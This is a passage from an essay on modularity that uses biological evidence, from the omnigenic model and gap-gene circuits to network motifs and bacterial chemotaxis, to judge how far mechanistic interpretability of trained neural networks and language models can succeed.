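Association studies also gave rise to the best-known argument against small disease modules. *An Expanded View of Complex Traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) points out that genetic associations with a disease tend to spread across most of the genome, including near many genes with no obvious connection to the disease, rather than cluster near genes in a few key pathways. In schizophrenia, for example, 108 locations had passed the usual statistical threshold, but they accounted for only about 10% of the explained variance,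 according to *Omnigenic architecture of human complex traits* (Pritchard, 2018).

Boyle and colleagues called their explanation the omnigenic model. In this model, a fairly small set of core genes acts directly on the trait, but regulatory networks are so interconnected that nearly every other gene active in the relevant cells affects the core genes indirectly. Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) later formalized the model in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, separating the direct and indirect effects.

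Many weak effects can together outweigh a few strong ones. Suppose a trait has 20 core genes that each account for 0.5% of its genetic variation, and 9,000 peripheral genes that each account for 0.01%. Each core gene accounts for 50 times as much variation as a peripheral one, but the peripheral genes together account for 90% of the total.

Another possible explanation is that a disease combines several processes, each with its own genes. Diabetes, for instance, depends on blood fats, body fat and the cells that make insulin. But *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* reports that even a simple trait such as blood urate level can depend on a huge number of variants. Recognisable core genes and pathways still stood out, as the omnigenic model predicts.

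Critics of the omnigenic model mostly think it makes biology too simple. *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model* (2018) objects to the assumption that each disease has relatively few core genes, and argues that experiments should not be designed around the search for them. Choobdar and colleagues are more hopeful. The modules found in their challenge contained only dozens of genes, and most matched core disease processes. They suggest that core genes cluster together while genes with indirect effects are scattered across the network. More recently, *The Enigma of Finnish and Sardinian Type 1 Diabetes Incidence* called the omnigenic model "well-supported".

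The omnigenic model suggests that studying modules in isolation can miss many small effects that add up. Ignoring any one peripheral gene does little harm, but ignoring all of them could leave most of the differences between people unexplained. Simon partly allowed for this, since his investigator still needed to know the average state of the other rooms.

The model is weaker evidence about how a cell works. Association studies measure the effects of genetic differences between people, so they cannot detect a gene that is essential to a process if everyone has the same version. A biologist could understand how the core genes produce a trait and still be unable to predict who will have it.

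### When a connection changes the part upstream

Biologists who understand two modules separately may still be wrong about how the modules behave together. While a transcription factor molecule is bound to DNA, it isn't available for anything else, so connecting a new target to a module ties up some of the module's output. Del Vecchio and colleagues call this effect retroactivity. They compare it to connecting a second water tank to a first, which changes the pressure at the first tank's outlet.

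Suppose a cell makes a transcription factor at rate k, and each molecule breaks down at rate δ. On its own, the concentration X changes at a rate of k − δX. Binding is much faster than making proteins, so once downstream binding sites are connected, the unbound protein changes at approximately this rate:

(k − δX)(1 − R), where R = 1 / [1 + (1 + X/K)² / (P/K)]

P is the concentration of binding sites, and K is the concentration of unbound protein at which half the sites are occupied. R is the share of any added protein that binds to the sites. R is small when sites are few, when they bind weakly or when there is plenty of protein.

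Del Vecchio and colleagues simulated a clock protein whose production rose and fell over about 21 hours. They set K to 1 and P to 100, and X averaged 1, so R is 1/(1 + 4/100), or about 0.96, and the unbound protein responds at only 4% of its original speed. Without the downstream sites, its concentration swings between about 0.1 and 1.9. With them, the equation gives a swing of less than 0.1 on either side of 1, and the peaks come more than three hours later, so a biologist who had studied the clock alone would badly mispredict both the size and the timing of its signal.

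This is an extreme case. If P were 1, R would be only 0.2. Retroactivity also doesn't change the resting level, because if k is constant, the protein still settles where k = δX. Del Vecchio and colleagues also show that a cell could protect a module by adding phosphate groups to a protein and removing them quickly enough. The protein can then pass on a signal with little disturbance from whatever receives it. *Modularity in Signaling Systems* cites experiments in test tubes and living cells in which signalling modules were not generally modular but could be tuned to become so.

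*Modular Composition of Gene Transcription Networks* notes that modules also affect one another by slowing the cell's growth or competing for shared resources. *Retroactivity in the Context of Modularly Structured Biomolecular Systems* concludes that biological systems are neither properly modular nor fully interconnected, and calls them "quasi-modular". A biologist who knows the relevant quantities can calculate retroactivity with a formula and correct for it. Retroactivity has no direct equivalent when a trained network runs, because a later neuron can read an earlier one's activation without depleting it.

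### Modules that share their parts

Retroactivity concerns modules that are separate before somebody connects them. A harder case is two modules made of the same genes. Jiménez, Cotterell and colleagues (2017), in *A spectrum of modularity in multi‐functional gene circuits*, searched for two-gene circuits that could produce two patterns, lateral induction and lateral inhibition, in a row of 33 simulated cells. In lateral induction, a state spreads from each cell to its neighbours until all the cells share it. In lateral inhibition, each cell prevents its neighbours from sharing its state, so the cells alternate.

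They examined all 1,200 possible wirings and tried ten million settings for each. Of these wirings, 584 could produce lateral induction and 632 could produce lateral inhibition, including 258 that could do both with different settings. When they fixed the strengths of the interactions and let only the background activity of one gene change, 72 wirings could still switch between the two patterns.

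Jiménez and colleagues divide these circuits into two classes. Hybrid circuits contain a simpler circuit for each pattern, so a biologist can separate the two on paper even though they share both genes. Emergent circuits can't be split this way. One contains a simpler circuit for lateral inhibition but needs all of its connections to produce lateral induction. The emergent circuits were as robust as the hybrids, so there is no obvious reason why cells wouldn't use them.

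The search covered only one pair of patterns, and only in simulation, so it can't show how common emergent circuits are in real cells. The emergent circuits could still be understood. Jiménez and colleagues worked out how the emergent circuit produces lateral induction by following how its stable state moves over time. With two genes they could plot this on paper, but the same analysis would be much harder for a circuit of 50 genes that couldn't be divided into modules.

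Verd and colleagues studied overlapping modules in a real network, the gap genes, which help divide a fly embryo into segments. Four of these genes, *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant*, are active in broad bands along the embryo. They regulate one another so densely that the network has no structural modules. Verd and colleagues removed one gene at a time from a detailed model that matched measurements from embryos, and checked where along the embryo this made no important difference.

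| Position, from the front of the embryo | Gene the model can do without | Genes that remain | Boundaries between bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–47% | *knirps* | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *giant* | Stay in place |
| 49–59% | *giant* | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* | Stay in place up to 52%, move forward beyond it |
| 61–75% | *hunchback* | *Krüppel*, *knirps*, *giant* | Move forward |

All three sets of genes have the same wiring, which can work as a switch or an oscillator depending on the strengths of the interactions and the inputs. When Verd and colleagues simulated each set alone, it reproduced the full model's behaviour reasonably well in its own region. They therefore count the three sets as dynamical modules, although any two share two genes and *Krüppel* belongs to all three.

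The third set stopped matching the full model 63% of the way along the embryo, possibly because a fourth set takes over there. Each dynamical module also contains three of the network's four genes, so isolating one saves little effort. The case shows that dynamical modules can exist without structural ones, but not that they make a large network much simpler.

The study by Verd and colleagues also connects dynamical modules with evolutionary ones. In the scuttle fly *Megaselia abdita*, the point where boundaries start to move is at about 40% instead of 52%, and *Krüppel* represses *hunchback* more strongly. When the researchers strengthened this interaction in their model, the middle set changed its behaviour and the transition moved forward. The front set uses the same interaction, but its boundaries stayed in place. One behaviour can therefore evolve while another stays the same, even if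 they share genes and the interaction that changed. The stronger repression accounts for only part of the difference between the flies, because moving the transition all the way to 40% would take further changes in the front set.

### The kind of module that circuits need

The evidence is against cells being made of separate structural modules with one job each. Densely connected groups of genes exist and often share a role, but their boundaries depend on the method used to find them and the network studied. A functional module can also behave differently once another component is connected to it. The dynamical definition holds up best, where a module is a set of parts that, given the right inputs, reproduces one behaviour in a stated context. Support for this definition is still narrow, since the clearest case is a network of four genes.

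To explain a single behaviour, a circuit in a trained network must be much smaller than the whole network, or isolating it gains nothing. The rest of the network must also have little total influence on it, or an influence simple enough to replace with a few inputs. Testing outside parts one at a time would not be enough to establish this, because many small effects can add up to a large one, as in the omnigenic model. The circuit doesn't need to be densely wired or to vary independently under evolution or training, and it can share parts with other circuits.

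Explaining a whole network is harder, because researchers would need a circuit for each behaviour and an account of how the circuits affect one another. If new contexts keep requiring new circuits, researchers could understand every circuit they have studied and still be unable to predict the next one. The biological evidence is therefore a reason to doubt that local explanations will combine into an explanation of the whole network, but not a reason to reject the local explanations themselves. Researchers need to test whether trained networks have the same kind of overlap.

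Overlap matters most for control. Removing a harmful ability from a model while leaving the rest intact requires parts that other abilities don't use, which a dynamical module isn't guaranteed to have. In the fly embryo, removing *Krüppel* would disrupt all three modules, but strengthening its repression of *hunchback* changed the behaviour of only one of the two modules that share that interaction. When circuits overlap, adjusting a connection may work where removing a part would do too much damage.

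## When wiring reveals function in small circuits

In the fly embryo, three sets of genes with the same wiring behaved differently, so a biologist could not have inferred what each set did from the wiring alone. Some other small circuits are easier to understand from their wiring. Biologists found several of them by searching for wiring patterns that occur unusually often, then asking what each pattern could do. Wentworth's optimism rested largely on this work.

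### Counting patterns

The best-known network motif is the feed-forward loop, in which X regulates Y and both regulate Z. *Network Motifs* (Milo et al., 2002) reports 40 of these loops in an *E. coli* network with 424 nodes and 519 edges.

To judge whether 40 is a lot, a researcher needs to know how many would appear by chance. The simplest comparison scatters the edges at random. With N nodes and E edges, there are N² places an edge could go, counting self-regulation, so each place has an edge with probability E/N², as lecture slides from the University of Helsinki (2009) explain. There are about N³ ways to choose X, Y and Z in order, and each choice needs three particular edges:

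expected loops ≈ N³ × (E/N²)³ = (E/N)³ = (519/424)³ ≈ 1.8

This comparison overstates how unusual the motif is, because a few transcription factors in the real network regulate many genes. Two of these will share targets by chance, and a single edge between them then creates a feed-forward loop with every shared target. Milo and colleagues therefore compared the real network with 1,000 randomized ones in which every node kept its own number of incoming and outgoing edges. Biocircuits' *Analysis of feedforward loops*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes one way to do this by cutting every arrow in half and joining each head to a randomly chosen tail.

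These randomized networks had 7 feed-forward loops on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Uneven numbers of connections therefore explain a rise from about 2 loops to 7, but not the other 33 in the real network. The real count is about ten standard deviations above the randomized average.

The other motif in *E. coli* was the bi-fan, in which two transcription factors both regulate the same two genes. None of the other three-node or four-node patterns passed the test. Both motifs also appeared in yeast and in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*:

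| Network | Feed-forward loops: real | Randomized | Bi-fans: real | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 203 | 47 ± 12 |
| Yeast | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 1,812 | 300 ± 40 |
| *C. elegans* biological neurons | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 127 | 55 ± 13 |

The excess should also be clearer in larger networks, because the expected number of loops, (E/N)³, depends only on the number of edges per node. If a network doubles in size but keeps the same number of edges per node, the expected number stays at about 2. In *E. coli*, however, Milo and colleagues found that feed-forward loops made up about the same share of three-node patterns in large pieces of the network as in small ones, so their number kept growing. The excess is also too large for ordinary gaps in the data to explain, since it remains when a quarter of the known connections are randomly removed or rearranged.

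### The delay in a feed-forward loop

A count cannot show what a pattern does, but a short calculation can. Suppose X and Y are both activators and Z needs both of them, which is AND logic. A signal switches X on at time zero. X is ready to act on Z immediately, but the cell still has to make Y, whose concentration rises towards a steady level Yₛ:

Y(t) = Yₛ(1 − e^(−at))

Here a is the rate at which the cell removes Y, either by breaking it down or by diluting it as the cell grows. Z switches on when Y reaches a threshold K. Setting Y(t) = K and solving for t gives the delay:

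delay = ln[1 / (1 − K/Yₛ)] / a

If growth alone removes Y and the cells double every 30 minutes, then a = ln 2 / 30 per minute. With a threshold at half the steady level, the delay is ln 2 / a, or 30 minutes. A threshold at 90% of the steady level would lengthen the delay to about 100 minutes.

When the signal stops, X switches off and production of Z ends at once, however much Y remains, because Z needs both activators. The loop therefore filters out brief signals. After a 20-minute pulse, Y has reached only 37% of its steady level, and Z never switches on.

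In *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003) tested this in living *E. coli*. The genes for digesting the sugar arabinose are in a feed-forward loop of this kind, and a small molecule called cAMP activates X. For comparison, the researchers used the genes for digesting lactose, which also respond to cAMP, and neutralised the repressor of these genes to leave them under simple control. They used fluorescent proteins to track the activity of each set of genes from minute to minute.

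In data that Biocircuits reproduces, the lactose genes had reached 29% of their final level about 23 minutes after the researchers added cAMP, while the arabinose genes had reached only 6%. When cAMP fell, the two declined together, to 80% and 77% after about 20 minutes. The arabinose delay of roughly 20 minutes is about as long as the stray pulses of cAMP that occur when the bacteria move between growth conditions.

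The arabinose and lactose systems differ in more than the loop, so other differences could also explain the result. Experiments on the flagellum genes tested a loop more directly. These genes follow something close to OR logic, where either activator is enough, so the prediction is reversed. Z should switch on at once, then stay on after the signal ends until Y has decayed. The flagellum genes stayed on for about an hour longer, and when the researchers deleted the gene for Y, the extra hour disappeared.

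These experiments show how the loops behave, but not whether the behaviour helps the cell. *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* still describes the benefit of filtering noisy signals as a hypothesis.

### Objections to reading function from motifs

Randomized networks are a fair comparison only if they reproduce every feature of the real network unrelated to function. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004) argued in *Comment on "Network Motifs"* that Milo and colleagues' randomized networks did not. Biological neurons connect mostly to their neighbours. If X is near Y and Y is near Z, then X is probably near Z too, so triangles of connections form easily. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues built a toy network in which nodes connected at random, but more often to nearby nodes. It had the same motifs as the worm's nervous system, though nothing had selected them for a function.

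Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) defended their approach in *Response to comment on "network motifs"*. The distance argument applies less readily to genes, because a transcription factor can drift to binding sites all over a bacterium's DNA. Other processes could still produce an excess of loops. For example, the cell's ancestors could have copied one successful loop many times, but in most cases this doesn't seem to have happened. Similar target genes in different organisms often belong to feed-forward loops whose transcription factors are unrelated, which suggests that the same wiring evolved repeatedly.

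This makes selection for function more plausible but doesn't prove it. Lim, Lee and Tang (2013), in *Design Principles of Regulatory Networks*, accept that historical accidents could have made some motifs common. The test would also miss a pattern that matters to the cell but isn't especially frequent, as Milo and colleagues acknowledged.

A different objection is that even a motif that is convincingly more common than chance would predict may have no characteristic behaviour. In 2006, Piers Ingram, Michael Stumpf and Jaroslav Stark simulated the bi-fan with many plausible combinations of rates and internal details. They found no typical response, and some versions responded in opposite ways. Real cells show the same problem. The flagellum and arabinose genes are both in feed-forward loops, but the flagellum loop delays switching off while the arabinose loop delays switching on.

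The arrows of a feed-forward loop don't fully specify the circuit. Each of the three edges can activate or repress, which gives eight types, and combining the inputs to Z with AND or OR logic doubles that to 16. In *E. coli*, 46% of the loops have three activating edges, like the loop in the calculation above. In another 37%, X activates both Y and Z, and Y represses Z. Z then rises quickly and falls back once enough Y has accumulated, producing a pulse. *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* attributes the main behaviours of feed-forward loops to the difference in delay between the two routes to Z and to the logic that combines them.

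But a circuit's function is much less uncertain once a biologist knows the signs and the logic. In the AND loop, Z switches on after a delay and switches off without one for any threshold below Yₛ, and the rates determine only how long the delay lasts. In Biocircuits' simulations, varying the relative sensitivity of Y and Z to X over three orders of magnitude changed the delay only about threefold. The objection is therefore strong against inferring function from arrows alone, but weaker against an explanation that includes what each edge does and how the target combines its inputs.

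*Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* presents the broadest version of the objection. In this survey of three-gene circuits, Joshua Payne and Andreas Wagner found that most wiring patterns can perform any one of the simplest functions, and that a single wiring pattern could produce anywhere from 12 to nearly 30,000 different patterns of gene activity. But far fewer wirings could perform several functions. Real circuits may need to do so, and they also have to keep working when protein levels vary.

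A search described by Lim and colleagues shows how much that last requirement can matter. It tested about 16,000 three-enzyme networks, each with 10,000 sets of rates, to find those that respond to a change in input and then return to their original output. Only about 400, or 2.5%, did this for a reasonable number of the sets. All 400 belonged to two families, one with negative feedback and one with a feed-forward loop whose two routes have opposite effects. Wiring can therefore be informative when a function is demanding and has to survive changes in the rates, though it reveals little about simple functions.

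Understanding every feed-forward loop would still leave most of the network unexplained. More than 70% of the operons (genes or groups of genes transcribed as a unit) in the *E. coli* network connect to a few dense regions where the targets of many transcription factors overlap. To know what such a region does, a biologist would need to know how each operon responds to combinations of transcription factors, and this had been worked out for few operons when the motifs were discovered. In the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, however, four linked feed-forward loops control much of spore formation. They produce two successive pulses of gene activity, followed by a lasting rise in the activity of a third group of genes, and the behaviour of each loop in isolation explains this pattern. Understanding individual motifs can sometimes explain a larger circuit, at least when their connections are this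 orderly.

### How bacteria adapt to a chemical signal

Biologists have explained one small circuit much more fully, and they found it without counting motifs. *E. coli* swims in straight runs separated by tumbles that point it in a new direction. Active receptors make it tumble more often. A chemical that attracts the bacterium lowers their activity, so it swims straight for longer while conditions improve. Within minutes, the tumbling rate returns to its earlier level even though the attractant is still there. This return, called adaptation, lets the bacterium respond to a further rise in attractant.

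Two enzymes are responsible. CheR attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active, and CheB removes them. In 1997, Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed that adaptation would be exact if CheR worked at a constant rate and CheB acted only on active receptors. In a simplified version of their model, M is the number of methyl groups, A is the receptors' activity, and r and b describe how fast the enzymes work:

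rate of change of M = r − bA

M stops changing only when A = r/b. The amount of attractant doesn't appear in this expression, so it cannot affect the level activity returns to. If r = 1 and b = 4, resting activity is 0.25. When an attractant cuts activity to 0.1, CheR still adds methyl groups at a rate of 1, but CheB removes them at only 0.4, so they accumulate and activity climbs back to 0.25. A bacterium with twice as much CheR would have a resting activity of 0.5, but it would also return exactly to that level.

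Barkai and Leibler's proposal therefore predicted that changing the amount of enzyme would alter the resting tumbling rate and the time needed to adapt, but not the precision of adaptation. Uri Alon, Barkai, Leibler and Michael Surette published a test in 1999, in which they varied the amount of CheR over a roughly hundredfold range. The tumbling rate and adaptation time changed greatly, while adaptation remained precise. Earlier models could also adapt exactly, but only if their rates were finely tuned, so they would have failed this test.

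Wiring alone would not have been enough here either. If CheR slowed as the receptors filled with methyl groups, r would fall as M rose, and activity would not fully recover. Lim and colleagues report that both families of adapting networks have a few critical values like this, while most of their other rates matter little.

### A working model of the sea urchin embryo

Chemotaxis involves only a few kinds of protein, and they are signalling proteins rather than genes that regulate one another. The gene regulatory network of the early sea urchin embryo is a larger test. Eric Davidson's group spent years mapping its connections by disabling genes and altering the DNA beside a gene to find which binding sites it needed.

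A small part of the network shows how wiring controls which cells build the embryo's skeleton. The future skeleton cells are at one end of the embryo. In other cells, a repressor called HesC keeps the skeleton genes off. The future skeleton cells make another repressor, Pmar1, which turns off HesC, so the skeleton genes can switch on. If this wiring is correct, forcing every cell to make Pmar1 should turn on skeleton genes across the embryo, and so should removing HesC. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

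In *Predictive computation of genomic logic processing functions in embryonic development* (2012), Isabelle Peter, Emmanuel Faure and Davidson turned the whole diagram of about 50 genes into a computer model. Each gene was either on or off and had a logical rule for its inputs. They also supplied the cells' positions and the time each step takes. The model calculated which genes would be on in four regions of the embryo, hour by hour, for the first 30 hours. The results matched observations closely. The model also reproduced what happened when experimenters disabled genes or rearranged parts of the embryo.

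This model meets three of the four standards of success to some degree: a list of edges, predictions of interventions and an explanation that a person can follow. The predictions are not fully independent, because earlier experiments with disabled genes helped establish the edges. The model also covers only about 50 of the sea urchin's roughly 23,000 genes. Still, it would probably have failed if important edges had been missing or if gene regulation in the embryo couldn't be described edge by edge. Its success is therefore evidence against the strongest reading of the disappointing results from network inference.

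### What the understood circuits have in common

In each case, the researchers already had most of the edges from direct experiments on particular genes and proteins, so they did not have to rely on inferring edges from correlations in gene activity. They also started with a behaviour they could measure, such as a delay, a tumbling rate or the place where a gene is active, so they knew what they had to explain.

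The researchers also knew more than which components affected which others. The delay depends on AND logic, exact adaptation depends on CheB acting only on active receptors, and the sea urchin model needed a rule for every gene. Each explanation then led to a prediction that could have failed. In the flagellum and chemotaxis experiments, the researchers altered a component and saw one behaviour change while another stayed the same, which is more convincing than a good fit to existing data.

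A trained network's weights already give the signs and strengths of its connections, but an interpretability researcher still has to choose a behaviour that can be measured. Lim and colleagues regard rebuilding a function from unfamiliar components as one of the strongest proofs of a design rule. Olah and colleagues did something close to this when they built curve detectors by setting weights by hand, so the curve circuit compares well with the biological successes.

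### Motifs in trained networks

Olah and colleagues reported several recurring patterns, which they called motifs, in InceptionV1 and other image models. In the curve circuits, the weights rotate with the angle each neuron detects, a motif they called equivariance. In another motif, "unioning over cases", the network handles two versions of something separately and then combines them. Over three layers, for example, InceptionV1 has one pathway for dog heads that face left and a mirror image for those that face right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and both then feed neurons that respond to a head facing either way.

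They also list superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over neurons that mainly detect other features. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

Olah and colleagues suggested that studying motifs might eventually matter more than studying individual circuits, because understanding one motif would help with every circuit that contains it. However, they gave no counts and did not compare their networks with randomized ones. Their patterns also differ from biological motifs, because a program can find feed-forward loops without knowing what any gene does, but nobody could recognise the dog-head pattern without first working out which neurons respond to heads facing left and right. Some of the repetition may simply reflect the training images. Photographs contain curves at every angle, so a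 good image classifier probably needs a similar detector for each.

*A Path Already Walked* (2026) proposes stricter comparisons for transformers, the networks behind most language models. It borrows them from the study of brain networks, where researchers have used motif counts for two decades. A transformer has no single wiring diagram, since its parts could be neurons, attention heads or features, and an edge could stand for a weight, a correlation or the effect of an intervention. Researchers would therefore have to state what counts as a part and an edge, which inputs they used, which randomized networks they compared with and what behaviour the result should predict.

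The randomized networks should keep the real network's architecture, edge density, number of edges at each part and order of layers. Layer order matters because information passes only from earlier layers to later ones as a transformer processes a token, so three parts in different layers that are all connected to one another must form a feed-forward loop. If the randomized network ignored the layers, each of the three edges could point either way, giving six arrangements that are feed-forward loops and two that are feedback loops. A real network with the same number of triangles would then have a third more feed-forward loops than the randomized one, purely because of how engineers arranged its layers.

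One proposed test is to compare the motif profiles of models fine-tuned for different behaviours. The idea fails if the differences between profiles disappear when researchers use suitable randomized networks as the baseline. For a first study, *A Path Already Walked* recommends treating attention heads as the parts and the measured effects of interventions as the edges. Any statistic about the network's shape would then have to predict the results of held-out interventions better than a simple count of components does.

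The proposal includes no experiments on transformers, so it doesn't yet show that they have motifs in the biological sense. According to the proposal, the answer could also change with the cut-off for a strong edge, the choice of prompts or the treatment of positive and negative effects. With that much freedom, a researcher could easily find an excess of some pattern by accident. Fixing these choices in advance and checking the result on another model would reduce the risk. Finding out what the pattern does would take a further experiment, like the deletion of Y from the flagellum loop, which is much easier to do in a trained network than in a cell.

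## Why evolution or training might produce modules

Knowing why modules form would help researchers judge whether to expect them in trained networks. Biologists have proposed several explanations, each of which depends on some condition during evolution. Researchers can fairly easily check whether training meets the same condition because, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* points out, nothing about the learning process is hidden.

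When researchers simulate the evolution of networks towards a fixed goal, the networks nearly always end up non-modular, so modules need explaining. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains that non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones and usually perform better. Even a network that starts out modular soon loses its modules, because many possible mutations would connect one module to another, and at least one of them almost always improves performance. Gradient descent also rewards only performance unless developers add something else, so it is reasonable to expect trained networks to be non-modular by default too.

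### Goals that change but share sub-goals

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modules form when an organism's goals keep changing but share the same sub-goals. One of their simulated networks received eight pixels and had to recognise certain patterns, or "objects", in the left and right halves. The goal alternated between reporting whether there was an object on both sides and reporting whether there was one on either side. A network with a separate detector for each side only has to rewire the final step after each change. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* reports that networks in such simulations evolved a module for each sub-goal. It also reports that, in nature, bacteria from more variable environments tended to have more modular metabolic networks.

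However, *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* reports that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and does not occur in some types of network. It is also unclear how many natural environments change in this way.

Many tasks in a language model's training text share sub-tasks. For example, both Python and ordinary prose require closing brackets. But training usually mixes these tasks throughout, so the goal barely changes and a tangled network never has to rewire.

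*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* offers an explanation that fits training better. It proposes that modules form when one genotype has to produce a new pattern of gene activity while preserving an old one, as in an animal with several cell types. In simulations described in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, gene networks became more modular after selection for a second pattern, especially if they had few connections. Similarly, a language model has to handle code, poetry and arithmetic with one set of weights. But most language models are densely connected, which should weaken the effect.

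### A cost on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, produced modules without changing the goal. In their version of the eight-pixel task, networks always had to detect whether both sides contained an object. In half the runs, selection depended only on performance. In the other half, it also favored networks with shorter connections, but connection length counted only a quarter of the time.

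After 25,000 generations, the modularity score Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs fell into different modules in 56% of the runs with the connection cost and in none of the runs without it. The connection cost did not harm performance, as the median network was 100% accurate with it and 98% accurate without it.

Clune and colleagues found that networks could perform perfectly at any level of modularity, so selection for performance alone gave modular ones no advantage. Among these networks, those with the lowest penalty for connections were modular. The modules also sped up adaptation. When the goal changed from "both sides" to "either side", networks that had evolved with the penalty typically adapted in three generations, compared with 65 for those that had evolved without it.

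Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. Gene networks may face such a penalty, since the space for binding sites near a gene is limited, but Clune and colleagues left that for others to test.

A trained network has no physical wires, so the closest equivalent to a penalty on wiring is a penalty on its weights. The most common, weight decay, in effect penalises the square of each weight. Suppose a signal needs a total strength of 1 and can travel by either or both of two equivalent routes. One connection with a weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while two connections with weights of 0.5 give 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Weight decay therefore favours spreading the signal over more connections, whereas a penalty on wiring favours fewer. An L1 penalty, which applies to the absolute size of weights, is 1 in both cases. L1 can push useless weights all the way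 to zero, but only a penalty for each connection favours the single route.

### Modules that nobody selected for

Modules could also be a side effect of how networks grow, as *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* notes in its review of earlier theories. Cells sometimes accidentally copy a gene. The copy starts with much the same regulators and targets as the original, so repeated copying builds groups of genes that share many partners. Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde showed that simulated networks grown by copying and random rewiring become modular without selection. Michael Lynch argued in 2007 that such processes could explain many features of gene networks that biologists credit to selection. For instance, if a copied gene has two jobs, each copy may lose a different one, which separates the jobs without benefiting the cell.

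Ordinary training starts from random weights and doesn't copy neurons. *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (Frank, 2025) shows how much a random network can already do. In a reservoir network, the internal connections are random and fixed, and learning adjusts only how the output combines the nodes' activity. Frank's example had 20 nodes and learned to predict a signal made of three waves, though its output used only seven of the nodes. Such a circuit can do its job precisely even though its individual nodes and connections have almost no relation to that job, so a researcher who starts from the parts might never work out what the whole does.

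Gradient descent changes a network's internal weights, which should tie them more closely to the network's function. Frank knows of no well-developed theory that predicts whether evolution and machine learning will arrive at essentially different designs, so for now researchers have to measure trained networks to find out whether they are modular.

### Early measurements

The first careful measurements used networks tiny by current standards. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) looked for structural modules. The researchers used a program to divide each network into 12 groups of neurons, then added up the share of each group's connection weight that led outside it. A lower total means a more modular network. Before training, the total for their basic networks was 10.2 to 10.4 out of a possible 12. They also compared each trained network with 50 copies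 whose weights were shuffled within each layer, to check whether the arrangement of the weights mattered, not just their sizes.

Most trained networks were more modular than untrained ones, but many were no more modular than their shuffled copies. In the basic networks, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, improved both comparisons. Weight penalties lowered the total but made the networks less modular relative to shuffled copies, so they had not organised the connections into groups. In a small image network, however, weight decay improved both measures. Six large image classifiers were more modular than 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

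Filan and colleagues also tested whether a task with separable parts leads to separate groups of neurons. They trained networks on pairs of digits. In one version, the two digits always matched and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. Networks trained on the sums were more modular relative to their shuffled copies, as the researchers had expected, but their raw modularity scores were no better.

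*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) looked for functional modules by freezing a trained network's weights and using a program to learn which ones could be deleted without harming a chosen task. One set of networks had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, from separate inputs. A single adder could have computed both, but a recurrent network (one that processes its input over several steps) learned a separate adder for each. Deleting the weights needed for the first sum reduced the network's accuracy on that sum to 2% and left its accuracy on the other at 100%.

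This is functional modularity without reuse. Each adder is separate enough for interpretability researchers to study alone, but after explaining one, they still have to find and explain the other.

### Measurements on language models

Recent studies have found specialised groups of neurons in language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) traced the neurons involved in 46 tasks covering language and formal, social and physical reasoning. Tasks that depend on the same network in the human brain used overlapping neurons in the models, while tasks that depend on different brain networks used distinct ones. Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems. Their result supports a broad division of labour, but the neurons within a group, such as those for physical reasoning,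 might not divide further into modules.

*Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divided the neurons of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, into groups that matched recognisable skills. The researchers chose the number of groups. With ten groups, one covered programming. With 20, the programming group split into several, including one for analysing and debugging code. The DREAM challenge on modules had a similar ambiguity, since groups of very different sizes can all make sense.

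*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) provides a stricter test. It found thousands of small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B without choosing the behaviours in advance. Some were for grammatical agreement, others for copying or arithmetic. But a group of at most 128 neurons was both necessary and sufficient for the model's behaviour on only 10.3% of new prompts, even within a single layer. The method may have missed some groups, but if it didn't, most of the model's behaviour depends on larger sets of neurons.

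### Training networks to be legible

Developers can also train models with a limit on connections, which ordinary training lacks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with models that predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was still nonzero in the sparsest models.

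They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when the rest of the model was held at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on it.

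The circuit for quotation marks is simple enough to describe in full. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to where the closing mark belongs. The circuit uses nine of these components' 41 connections.

Another circuit detects nested lists by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05. If this explanation is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Like the best explanations of small biological circuits, this one led to a surprising prediction that could have turned out false.

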